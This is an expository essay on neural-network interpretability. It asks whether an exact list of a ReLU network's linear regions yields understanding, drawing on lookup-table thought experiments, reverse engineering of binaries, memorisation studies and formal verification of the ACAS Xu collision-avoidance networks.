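Most functions have no simple rule underlying their list of regions, though critics of such lists may seem to assume that there always is one. For example, a yes-or-no function of 20 binary inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so a table with one bit for each combination specifies the function.

Grünwald and Vitányi set out a counting argument showing that few of these tables have a much shorter description. Fewer than 2ᵐ bit strings are shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2ᵐ tables can have descriptions that short. Therefore, fewer than one table in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than the table itself. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

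Small networks cannot compute most of these functions. A network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has 2,201 parameters, which occupy 70,432 bits at 32 bits each. It can compute at most 2⁷⁰⁴³² different functions, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ that exist. The weights are a fairly short description of any function it computes. Understanding depends on whether there is a description that is much shorter than the weights, or at least easier to follow.

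If the weights were random, there would usually be no description much shorter than the full list of weights, because the same counting argument applies to strings of weights. Some strings are equivalent, since reordering the 100 hidden units and rescaling their weights doesn't change the function, but by a rough estimate this saves only about a twentieth of the 70,432 bits. Trained weights are not random in this way, because the training data have shaped them. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a trained network follows a shorter rule, and in some cases they have found one.

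Failing to find a rule does not prove that none exists. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which states that every formal system has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that a particular string is complex, even though nearly all long strings are. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, or about a hundred 32-bit weights. For a network of any practical size, researchers can therefore never be certain that they have found the simplest description.

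### Networks that memorise

Some networks have no short rule for what they learned, because their training data followed no rule. If someone labels images by tossing a coin and trains a network until it gets every label right, the network has to store the labels.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much networks can store in this way. They trained GPT-style language models on random sequences, which contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves, and calculated how many bits each trained model saved when used to compress the data. As they added more data, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83.

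Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, for small transformers that had to learn random labels. The tasks and training methods differed, so neither figure holds for neural networks in general. Transformers also have no exact region list, but a ReLU network trained on random labels must likewise store every label in its weights.

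One of Morris and colleagues' models had 6.86 million parameters, which took up about 27 megabytes. It memorised about 27 million bits, or about 3.4 megabytes. The memorised data were therefore a shorter description of what the model had learned than its weights were. Unlike the weights, however, the data do not determine what the model does with other inputs.

For a ReLU network that memorised arbitrary labels, the region list would usually be longer than the weights, and the weights would probably be longer than the labels. None of these descriptions would reveal a reason for the labels, because there was none. Researchers might still learn how the weights store and retrieve them. But the network labels a particular image "yes" only because the image had that label in the training data, so the region list does not omit a deeper explanation.

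Real data usually contain both rules and arbitrary facts. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text included the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. The model might have memorised the digits, or it might be able to calculate them. To separate the two, they compared each model with a larger one trained on much more text, and counted as memorised only what the larger model could not account for. Models trained on ordinary text memorised specific passages until they reached their storage capacity. When trained on more data than they could store, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns.

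Song and Ye studied a task that does have a rule, division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime as hours do on a clock. With the prime 113, memorising the answers to the 6,328 training problems would take about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, that would require about 55,000 parameters. The smallest models that solved nearly all of both the training problems and the unseen problems were slightly smaller. Song and Ye conclude that training can find a solution more compact than the raw data.

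Some models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training problems learned the general solution straight away instead of memorising them. Larger models memorised the training problems first and solved new problems only later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Song and Ye found that this delay tended to appear once a model was large enough to memorise the training problems faster than it could learn the general solution.

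Many trained networks probably contain both general rules and memorised exceptions, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect of networks that recognise everyday objects. The shortest description of such a network would state the rules and list the exceptions separately. In a region list, both appear as inequalities and an affine map, so a reader cannot tell from a single row whether it is part of a general rule or a single memorised example.

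## How good are the comparisons with lookup tables and compiled programs?

A lookup table stores the answer to each case separately, with no rule connecting the cases. A region list is similar, because a reader finds the right row and reads off what to do. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a large enough table could replace thinking, and their arguments help settle whether a large enough list could replace understanding. Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks prefer to compare a network to a compiled program.

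### A machine that looks up its replies

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour by looking up each reply. Its programmers first list every possible typed conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on.

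The machine would pass the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Block still says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

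Block was writing about the intelligence of machines, whereas the question about a region list is whether its reader understands the network. But Block notes that a person can be in the machine's position too, since someone could memorise replies in Chinese and converse well without understanding the language. The bank analyst with a searchable region list could similarly look up the network's outputs without understanding the network.

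*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This objection does not apply to region lists, because a network and its list give the same output for every input.

Another objection is that the machine would need too much memory to be built. Block estimates, very roughly, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence. He accepts that clever ways of saving memory would only postpone the problem, since the machine is meant "to substitute memory for intelligence".

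### Adding without knowing how to add

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) argues that we can't dismiss the size of such tables so easily. Its main target is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Nobody knows what that book would have to contain, so Levesque replaces conversation with addition.

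In Levesque's version, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the last number leads to a printed answer. Levesque agrees that someone who uses Book A is not adding.

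But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, though the usual estimate is closer to 10⁸⁰. A partial table would hardly ever help. If it had 10²⁰ entries, about the most anyone could store when Levesque was writing, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains four short procedures and a 100-entry table that gives the sum of any two digits. One procedure adds a digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 058, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, so the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1. Looking up 1 and 5 gives 06, and looking up 0 and 0 gives 00, so the answer is 065. The other procedures repeat these steps down each column of twenty digits and then across the ten columns. The whole sum takes 600 look-ups.

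Levesque claims that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. In his Book C, the person uses a device to look up the sum of any two ten-digit numbers and then follows instructions for combining the results. The device stores 10²⁰ answers, but Levesque still counts the procedure as addition, done in base ten billion instead of base ten. So the smaller size of Book B's table is not his only reason for counting it as addition.

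He cares whether the procedure extends to other cases. Someone with Book B or Book C could handle longer lists with perhaps one more page of instructions. Book A would need a new level with ten billion times as many entries to handle a twenty-first number.

Levesque concludes that no book that could exist would produce these sums without in effect teaching addition. He argues, without a formal proof, that once the table is too big to store, a procedure has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He thinks people would call any general procedure of this kind addition, however strange it looked.

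### Is a region list a lookup table?

Block and Levesque are both right, but about different questions. Block's thought experiment concerns whether a complete list would amount to understanding in principle, so the list's size is no objection to it. His machine shows that correct answers alone do not establish understanding. Levesque's point about size is decisive when the question is how a real system manages to give so many correct answers.

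Levesque's argument applies most directly to the network itself. The earlier network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units can have trillions of regions, but it has too few weights to store even one separate bit for each. It must therefore produce many of its formulas from the same parts, so in Levesque's terms it contains a method.

However, the network's method may not be one that anyone would recognise. Levesque can say that any general procedure for his task is a way of adding because he knows from the start that the task is addition. Nobody has an equally exact description of the task for a network that separates coats from pullovers. The network's size implies only that its regions share parts.

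A region list also tends to fail Levesque's test of whether it extends to other cases. The list for sorting four numbers has 24 rows, and the list for eight has 40,320. Someone with only the shorter list would have to start again to sort eight numbers, but the sorting method can be extended by adding more rounds of the same comparison.

But a region list is not really a Book A. Each row contains a formula, and in a region with any volume the formula covers infinitely many inputs. Levesque's own task shows how much difference this makes. A ReLU network can add twenty numbers with twenty hidden units, each of which receives one number and passes it to the output. As long as no number is negative, the output is

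x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀.

This one formula replaces all 10²⁰⁰ entries in Book A, and it also works for fractions and for numbers with more than ten digits. The person in Levesque's room couldn't use it without first knowing how to add. Each row in a region list gives a small calculation to carry out rather than a stored answer.

The rows also constrain one another, unlike the entries in a lookup table. A ReLU network's output never jumps, so the formulas on two sides of a boundary must agree along it, and can differ only by a multiple of the quantity that is zero there. In the seven-region network from the first section, the output changes from −y to −x where y = x. The difference between the formulas is y − x, which is zero on that boundary.

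With 784 inputs and one output, each region's formula has 785 numbers. But given the formula in one region and the boundary it shares with the next, only one more number is needed to get the next formula. Changing one formula alone would make the output jump at a boundary between regions, whereas the entries in a lookup table can be changed independently.

A region list is more like a lookup table when fewer of the inputs that people care about share a row. In the constrained boots-and-bags network, nearly all the training images shared one region, so the list was almost a single linear formula. Most borrowers in the credit-scoring data had a region to themselves, so for them the list was close to a table with one entry per person, even though each formula also covered infinitely many hypothetical borrowers. Most region lists fall somewhere between a table and a rule, although engineers do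 use genuine lookup tables of a practical size, for instance in aircraft collision avoidance.

### Weights as a compiled program

Programmers write source code with meaningful names and comments. A compiler translates the code into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run. The binary usually lacks the comments and many of the names, so people who need to understand it without the source code have to reverse engineer it.

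*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this work to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what algorithms neural networks carry out. It likens a network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and the outputs of its units to the contents of the computer's memory.

The comparison is relevant to region lists because Olah uses it to explain how anyone could understand a function with a huge number of possible inputs. The volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can examine all of it. Programmers avoid the same problem by reading the code, which Olah calls a "non-exponential description of the program's behavior". A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, and they could serve the same purpose if people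 can learn to read them.

The closest counterpart of a region list is the complete output of symbolic execution, not the binary. Symbolic execution is a technique for analysing programs, and Schlüter and colleagues used essentially the same technique to build their decision trees. A tool runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, follows both options at every decision, and records for each path a list of conditions and a formula for the output. It can discard impossible paths with a constraint solver, which checks whether a set of conditions can all be true.

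Each ReLU is a decision of this sort, so the correspondence is exact:

| Compiled program | ReLU network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights and biases |
| Decision that depends on the input | ReLU unit that can be on or off |
| One path through the program | Activation pattern |
| Conditions for following the path | Inequalities that define the region |
| Formula for the output on that path | Affine map |
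| Every possible path, written out separately | Region list |

A program can be harder than a network to describe case by case, because it may have infinitely many paths if the input determines how many times it repeats a loop. A ReLU network of the kind discussed here has no such loops, so its list of regions is always finite.

### How three lines become eight paths

The number of paths can grow exponentially even in a very simple program. Programmers call this path explosion. The following program looks at three numbers:

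```
total = 0
if x1 > 0: total = total + x1
if x2 > 0: total = total + x2
if x3 > 0: total = total + x3
```

The first decision creates two paths. If x1 is positive, the total becomes x1; otherwise it stays 0. The second decision splits each path in two, and the third splits each again, making eight paths. For example, if only x1 and x3 are positive, the total is x1 + x3. The decisions are independent, so all eight combinations can occur, and each has a different formula.

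With k numbers there are k decisions and 2ᵏ paths. Thirty such lines produce 1,073,741,824 paths, though a programmer could replace the lines with a short loop. A reader can see from the code that it adds up the positive numbers, but to learn this from the paths they would have to compare more than a billion different sums.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of k units can do the same job by calculating

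max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + … + max(0, xₖ).

The network's region list has 2ᵏ rows, as many as the list of paths. No two rows have the same formula, so merging duplicates would not shorten the list. The network needs only k units, each with one nonzero incoming weight and one outgoing weight.

Writing out the paths also removes subroutines, which are pieces of code used in several places. A program that sorts four numbers by the method in the previous section needs one subroutine, which compares two numbers and puts them in order, and six instructions to use it. Six comparisons have 64 possible combinations of results, but only 24 can occur if the numbers are all different. Written out in full, the 24 paths contain 144 comparisons, and nothing shows that they all come from the same subroutine.

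The sorting network's weights fall between these extremes. A network like this cannot send numbers back through the same units, so it needs six copies of the comparison, much as compilers sometimes paste a subroutine into every place that uses it. But each copy works for all 24 orders of the inputs, and later layers use its result in every case. Convolutional networks go further and reuse the weights themselves. A region list loses all of this reuse because it writes out a separate formula for each region.

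### How people read binaries

If listing every path were a good way to understand a program, reverse engineers would probably do it, since tools for symbolic execution already exist. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace how they had come to understand a program. Most analysed malware or looked for security flaws, and their original work had taken several hours to several weeks.

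They began with an overview. Fifteen of the 16 listed the program's strings (pieces of text such as error messages) and its calls to standard system functions. They then scanned the parts that looked most relevant for familiar patterns. Next, they tested specific guesses, usually by running the program under controlled conditions. Based on the results, they went back to scan other parts of the code.

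Participants read code line by line only when it was short or when running the program would have been difficult. Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. One participant started reading a short function in a card game and noticed that it counted from 0 to 51. He guessed that the numbers stood for a deck of cards, and he stopped reading once he had worked out what another variable was for. Another suspected that some malware used the Blowfish encryption method, so he ran a public version of Blowfish on the same data to see whether the results matched.

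Only two participants described using symbolic execution. They generally worked out by hand which values could reach a particular decision, and turned to a solver when the conditions became too complicated. Tracing paths could still be useful on a small scale. One participant checked the four paths through one function and established that the program could not read a piece of memory before anything had been written there.

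The participants spent a lot of effort making the code easier to read. Fourteen renamed variables as they worked out what each one was for. Nine used decompilers, which translate a binary back into something like source code. Participants knew that decompilers sometimes make mistakes. One said he still spent most of his time in a decompiler because it was wrong only in specific ways. Others switched to the exact instructions when something looked suspicious.

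These experts therefore often preferred a readable description with occasional errors to an exact one that was harder to follow. This is some evidence against the view that exactness makes a description easy to understand. But Votipka and colleagues studied a small group and did not measure whether the experts' methods worked better than others, so the evidence is only about what experts choose to do.

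The study also shows a weakness in the comparison between networks and binaries. Reverse engineers rely heavily on traces that people left behind, such as error messages, standard functions and familiar constants. A ReLU network's weights contain no error messages, and its units do not come with known purposes.

A statement such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. For this reason, Olah regards finding the equivalent of variables in a neural network as the central task. In some networks, individual units respond to one recognisable feature, which makes them natural candidates for variables. Many other units respond to several unrelated things, which Olah describes as a serious obstacle.

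### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard methods of analysis lead to understanding when the data are complete. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the results with methods that neuroscientists use on data from brains.

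Engineers already understand the chip, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the analyses would lead towards this description.

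"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled a chip's transistors one at a time. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one game failed. The transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it.

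Other analyses gave similarly misleading or shallow results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these matches revealed little about how the chip processes information.

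The data in this experiment differed from a region list. They included the wiring, which corresponds more closely to a network's weights, and records of activity, which are more like activation patterns for particular inputs. The result is still relevant, because a person can have an exact record of every part and miss the level of description at which the system makes sense. It suggests that statistical analysis of a region list might produce many correlations without revealing the algorithm.

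Neuroscientists disagreed about how much the experiment proved. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute, called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have many backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. He also said that in a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip keeps the two separate.

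Some of these objections have less force for ReLU networks, which always give the same response to the same input and do not change after training. The point about software applies differently to networks because their weights contain everything they have learned. The chip's wiring contains no information about Donkey Kong, which is a separate program, so even a perfect account of the wiring would not explain the game. Storing everything in the weights could make them more informative than the chip's wiring, but it also means that a network need not contain general-purpose parts, such as registers, for researchers to find.

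The straw-man charge is partly fair. Jonas and Kording describe their approach as a "naïve use" of the methods, and they studied only the first moments of three games. They suggest the results would have been more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for adders. They conclude only that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches, not that they could never understand it.

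Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed that one of those approaches could be improved. They disabled the units and connections of a small artificial network that played Space Invaders, first one at a time and then in many combinations. In the one-at-a-time tests, removing a particular unit's connection to itself did the most damage. Yet removing the whole unit, along with that connection, made little difference.

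Fakhar and Hilgetag then calculated how much each unit contributed to the score on average across different combinations of disabled units. By this measure, the same unit was the most important in the network. Testing parts one at a time can therefore give the wrong answer even when researchers test every part. But a better ranking doesn't explain what a unit does. To find that out, they had to examine how the important units affected one another.

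### Programs that nobody wrote

Reverse engineers have the advantage of knowing that a readable version of the program once existed, because a person or a compiler produced the binary from source code. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training a neural network turns a goal directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. Interpretability researchers are therefore trying to produce a readable version for the first time.

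The comparison with compiled programs supports the claim that region lists are hard to understand more strongly than the hope that weights can be understood. Writing out every path through a program discards shared parts that would make it easier to understand, and turning a network into a region list does the same. But this doesn't show that the shared parts of a trained network correspond to ideas a person could name. The comparison with lookup tables explains why someone can give all the right answers without understanding where they come from, but it makes region lists sound less informative than they are, because a single formula can sometimes be the whole explanation.

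## What can a complete list do if nobody understands it?

Even if people cannot understand a long region list, one can argue that they don't need to. A computer can search the list and answer questions about the network exactly. On this view, the list is useful in the same way as a database, which nobody reads from beginning to end.

### Representations made for machines

Computer scientists study this kind of usefulness in work on knowledge compilation, which translates a set of logical statements once, however slowly, into a form that lets a computer answer many later questions quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen such forms. It separates languages that people can read and write fairly easily from "target" languages, which only have to make questions quick to answer. Darwiche and Marquis remark that the most powerful target languages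 are unsuitable for people to interpret directly.

We can compare the forms of a logical description by their size and by the questions they make easy to answer, such as whether a conclusion follows, how many solutions exist and whether two descriptions are equivalent. The form most like a region list writes out every solution separately. It is among the best forms for answering questions, but also among the largest. For example, the statement "at least one of these 30 switches is on" has 1,073,741,823 solutions. The list lets anyone count them by counting rows, but it needs a row for each solution, while the original statement fits on one line.

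"Quickly" here is relative to the size of the compiled form, so a search through trillions of rows can still take years. Darwiche and Marquis therefore recommend deciding which questions matter and then choosing the most compact form that makes them easy to answer. By that standard, a full region list is a good choice only if no smaller form does the same.

### Turning questions into linear programs

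A region list makes many questions easy because everything in it is linear. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) defines the basic safety question as whether any allowed input produces an unsafe output. An engineer specifies the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs with linear inequalities.

Suppose a region's inequalities are Gx ≤ h, its formula is y = Ax + b, and an output is unsafe if Uy ≤ v. Substituting the formula gives

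UAx ≤ v − Ub,

which is another set of linear inequalities on the input. A linear program can determine whether any allowed input satisfies these inequalities and Gx ≤ h together. If one does, it is a counterexample. If no region contains one, the network is safe in the specified sense.

For example, a computer can use the list for the seven-region network from the first section to prove that the output never falls below −1 when x is at most 1. In five of the rows the output is never negative. Where 0 < y ≤ x, the output is −y, which is at least −1 because y ≤ x ≤ 1. Where y > x > 0, the output is −x, which is also at least −1. The computer doesn't need to recognise the formula max(−y, min(0, −x)), although a person who knows it has a shorter proof. If x can be as large as 2, the computer finds a counterexample such as (2, 1.5), where the output is −1.5.

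Three other questions work in a similar way:

- **Do two networks agree everywhere?** The computer finds each pair of overlapping regions, one from each list, and calculates the largest and smallest differences between their formulas over the overlap. The networks agree if every difference is zero. Two lists of a million rows have a trillion possible pairs, although most pairs will not overlap.
- **Which inputs receive a given label?** In each region, the computer adds inequalities requiring that label's score to be at least as high as the others. The answer is a collection of flat-sided shapes.
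- **Which inputs lead to a given state?** If the network predicts what a machine will do next, the computer finds the part of each region whose outputs lie in the target set. Repeating this gives the states that reach the target in two steps, three steps and so on.

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini offer the question about labels as a "model query". They developed it partly because they think the raw coefficients in each region "lack ease of interpretation". They acknowledge that their method does not scale to large models such as image classifiers.

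### Pendulums and runways

In a 2025 journal article, Vincent and Schwager used lists of regions to answer questions about how machines behave over time. They trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum with a weak motor and found that the network had 217 regions. They then asked from which positions and speeds the motor could always stop the pendulum from passing through its lowest point. After 10 hours, the computer returned 958 shapes, which formed three separate areas on a plot.

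Vincent and Schwager could explain these areas. In the middle area, the motor is strong enough to keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In the other two, the motor can hold the pendulum to one side of the lowest point but cannot lift it back to the top. A person can therefore understand the answer to a query without understanding the network, at least when the answer fits on a two-dimensional plot.

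Their largest example was a simulated aeroplane that steers along a runway using camera images. The combined network for the camera, controller and aeroplane had 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list. They solved Ax + b = x in each region and found three states in which the aeroplane would stay on the same course, two of them stable. They worked backwards for 51 steps to find large sets of starting positions from which the aeroplane was certain to settle into one of the stable states.

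The lists also revealed, unexpectedly, that several of the networks were invertible, meaning that each output came from exactly one input. The researchers could test for this by comparing the signs of certain determinants across all the regions. Invertibility made later searches faster. In one case, the search needed to explore only 2,735 of 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16.

Other exact tools cover only part of the input space or put the list in another form. SyReNN, by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, computes a network's exact linear pieces along a line or across a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. This can be practical even when the network has many inputs, but the result doesn't cover inputs outside the line or slice. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, converted small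 controllers into equivalent decision trees. Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on one standard control problem and up to twice as fast on another. They suggest verifying the tree and using the network to control the machine, so nobody would need to read the tree.

### From a table of advisories to 45 networks

The best-known test of exact methods is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

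To produce the advisories, engineers modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem of avoiding collisions with as few disruptive alerts as possible (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). They solved it by dynamic programming, which scores each action by its immediate penalty and the expected penalty of acting as well as possible afterwards.

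The result was a table whose entries depend on the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The original table was hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to 120 million situations with five scores each, but that still took more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

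Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The version that became the standard test case has 45 ReLU networks, and the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost determine which one is used. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, with 13,305 weights and biases in total. All 45 networks together take up about 2.4 megabytes. In simulated encounters, the network approach did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out the jumps between table entries.

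### Checking the networks

The networks only approximate the table, so researchers wanted proof that the networks still gave sensible advice. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for this purpose and ten properties to check. Property 3, for example, requires that a network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Bak and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

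A complete list would be very long even for one of these networks. The one-layer formula from earlier gives about 20 billion regions for 300 units and five inputs. Exact tools instead check only the inputs that a property covers. Bak and colleagues split this set of inputs one unit at a time, much as the layer-by-layer methods in the first section split the whole input space, and check each piece for unsafe outputs.

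Following one branch to the end before starting another helped them find unsafe cases sooner. With this and other improvements, they checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks using a laptop, and each of the 180 checks took under ten minutes.

*NNV* (2020) reports that exact analysis took a total of 1,371 seconds to show that 42 networks satisfied property 3 and three did not. An approximate method took 52 seconds but proved only 29 of them safe. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes another exact method, which computes every possible set of outputs. It could reuse the sets from property 1 to check property 2, the kind of reuse that knowledge compilation aims for.

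Vincent and Schwager compared this face-lattice method with their own and with two solvers, Reluplex and Marabou. These are some of their times for property 3, in seconds on a single processor core:

| Network | Result | Vincent and Schwager | Face lattices | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 3,8 | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5,6 | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

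Their method was fastest on the unsafe network because it can stop at the first region that contains a counterexample. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), whose method also moves from region to region, found the violations of property 3 in the first region it examined. For property 2, it usually had to examine up to 10,000 regions.

### Checking the table itself

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compiled five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory, into binary decision diagrams without using the networks. These diagrams, one of the target languages that Darwiche and Marquis had compared, are like decision trees that store identical branches only once. Each table covered nearly 90 million situations and took up 944 megabytes. The diagrams took up between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes and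 gave the same advisory for every entry.

The diagrams take up about 1.5 million lines of computer code. Nobody would read them for insight, but a desktop computer using them needed less than half a microsecond on average to find an advisory, compared with about 1.6 microseconds for a neural network.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that called for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% for turns, but their table had about a quarter as many entries, so the figures are not directly comparable.

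To check a property, Boniol and colleagues combined the diagram for the advisories with one for the property's conditions and one for a violation. If the result was empty, the property held. Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table, although earlier researchers had proved some of those four for some of the networks. Property 3 held on all five tables even though three of the networks violate it, which suggests that compressing the tables into networks introduced that fault. The comparison is not exact, because the check on the tables covers only the listed situations, while the networks also accept every value in between.

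When a table violates a property, either the table or the property could be wrong. Boniol and colleagues raise this problem without settling it. A counterexample shows an encounter and the table's advisory for it, but not the reason for that advisory. To find the reason, an engineer would have to go back to the model that produced the table, which includes assumptions about how aircraft move and penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. The table contains only the resulting scores, which the networks approximate, so neither shows the assumptions or penalties.

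The diagrams contain even less, because Boniol and colleagues kept only the best advisory for each situation and discarded the scores. This saved space, but the diagrams cannot handle several approaching aircraft at once, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each aircraft to choose an advisory.

Compiling the tables did produce one insight. When the software reordered the diagram's questions to make the diagram smaller, it consistently put those about the time until loss of vertical separation last. Boniol and colleagues infer that this time has little effect on the advisory, so it may have been a poor basis for dividing up the networks.

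### Questions that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu suits this approach unusually well because its inputs are distances, angles, speeds and times. An engineer can describe a head-on encounter by giving a range for each. If a network's inputs are pixels, a query has to be written as inequalities on pixel values, and nobody knows how to express "there is a person on the runway" in that form.

A computer could check whether a network ever gives a particular answer to a particular set of inputs. Searching for a concept such as deception is harder, because the computer would need a definition that covers what the network represents as true, what the listener is likely to conclude and perhaps why the network gave that answer. A complete list of regions does not supply this definition.

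Even a precise query may concern an inaccurate model of the world. In the runway example, Vincent and Schwager could not derive the camera's images from physics, so they adapted an earlier network that approximates the image the camera would capture from each position of the aeroplane. Their proof therefore covers an aeroplane that receives this network's images, and a real camera might capture a shadow or a patch of rain that the network never produces.

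Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes this a general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, warning of substantial gaps between the property people want, the specification that expresses it, the software that implements it and the real world. For example, one proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, but Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists don't know enough to write such a specification. Proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact can also fail in practice, and models with billions of parameters are far too large for current verification tools.

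Defenders can reply that some queries need no difficult concepts. For example, checking whether two networks always agree requires only the networks. This is useful to an engineer who wants to replace a trusted network with a smaller one. But a smaller network that always agrees with the trusted one also makes the same mistakes. Similarly, a network that matched the ACAS Xu tables perfectly would violate the same four properties as the tables do.

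A harder problem is that somebody has to think of the question. The tables contained their violations from the start, but checks of the networks could not reveal them. Vincent and Schwager only learned that their networks were invertible because they tested for invertibility. A person who understands a system can sometimes notice something odd before knowing what to ask, but a search through a list returns only what someone has specified.

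### Verifiers that avoid the list

Most leading verification tools do not produce a complete list. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with the branch-and-bound method.

Bound propagation calculates limits on each unit's total over a whole set of inputs. Suppose a unit receives y − x, where y is between 0 and 1 and x is between 2 and 3. Its total is between −3 and −1, so the unit is off for every input in the set, and the tool can skip the case where it is on. If the limits on the final output rule out every unsafe value, the tool has proved that the network is safe in every region in the set without listing the regions. If the limits are too loose, the tool splits the problem, for example by treating a unit's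 on and off cases separately, and tries again.

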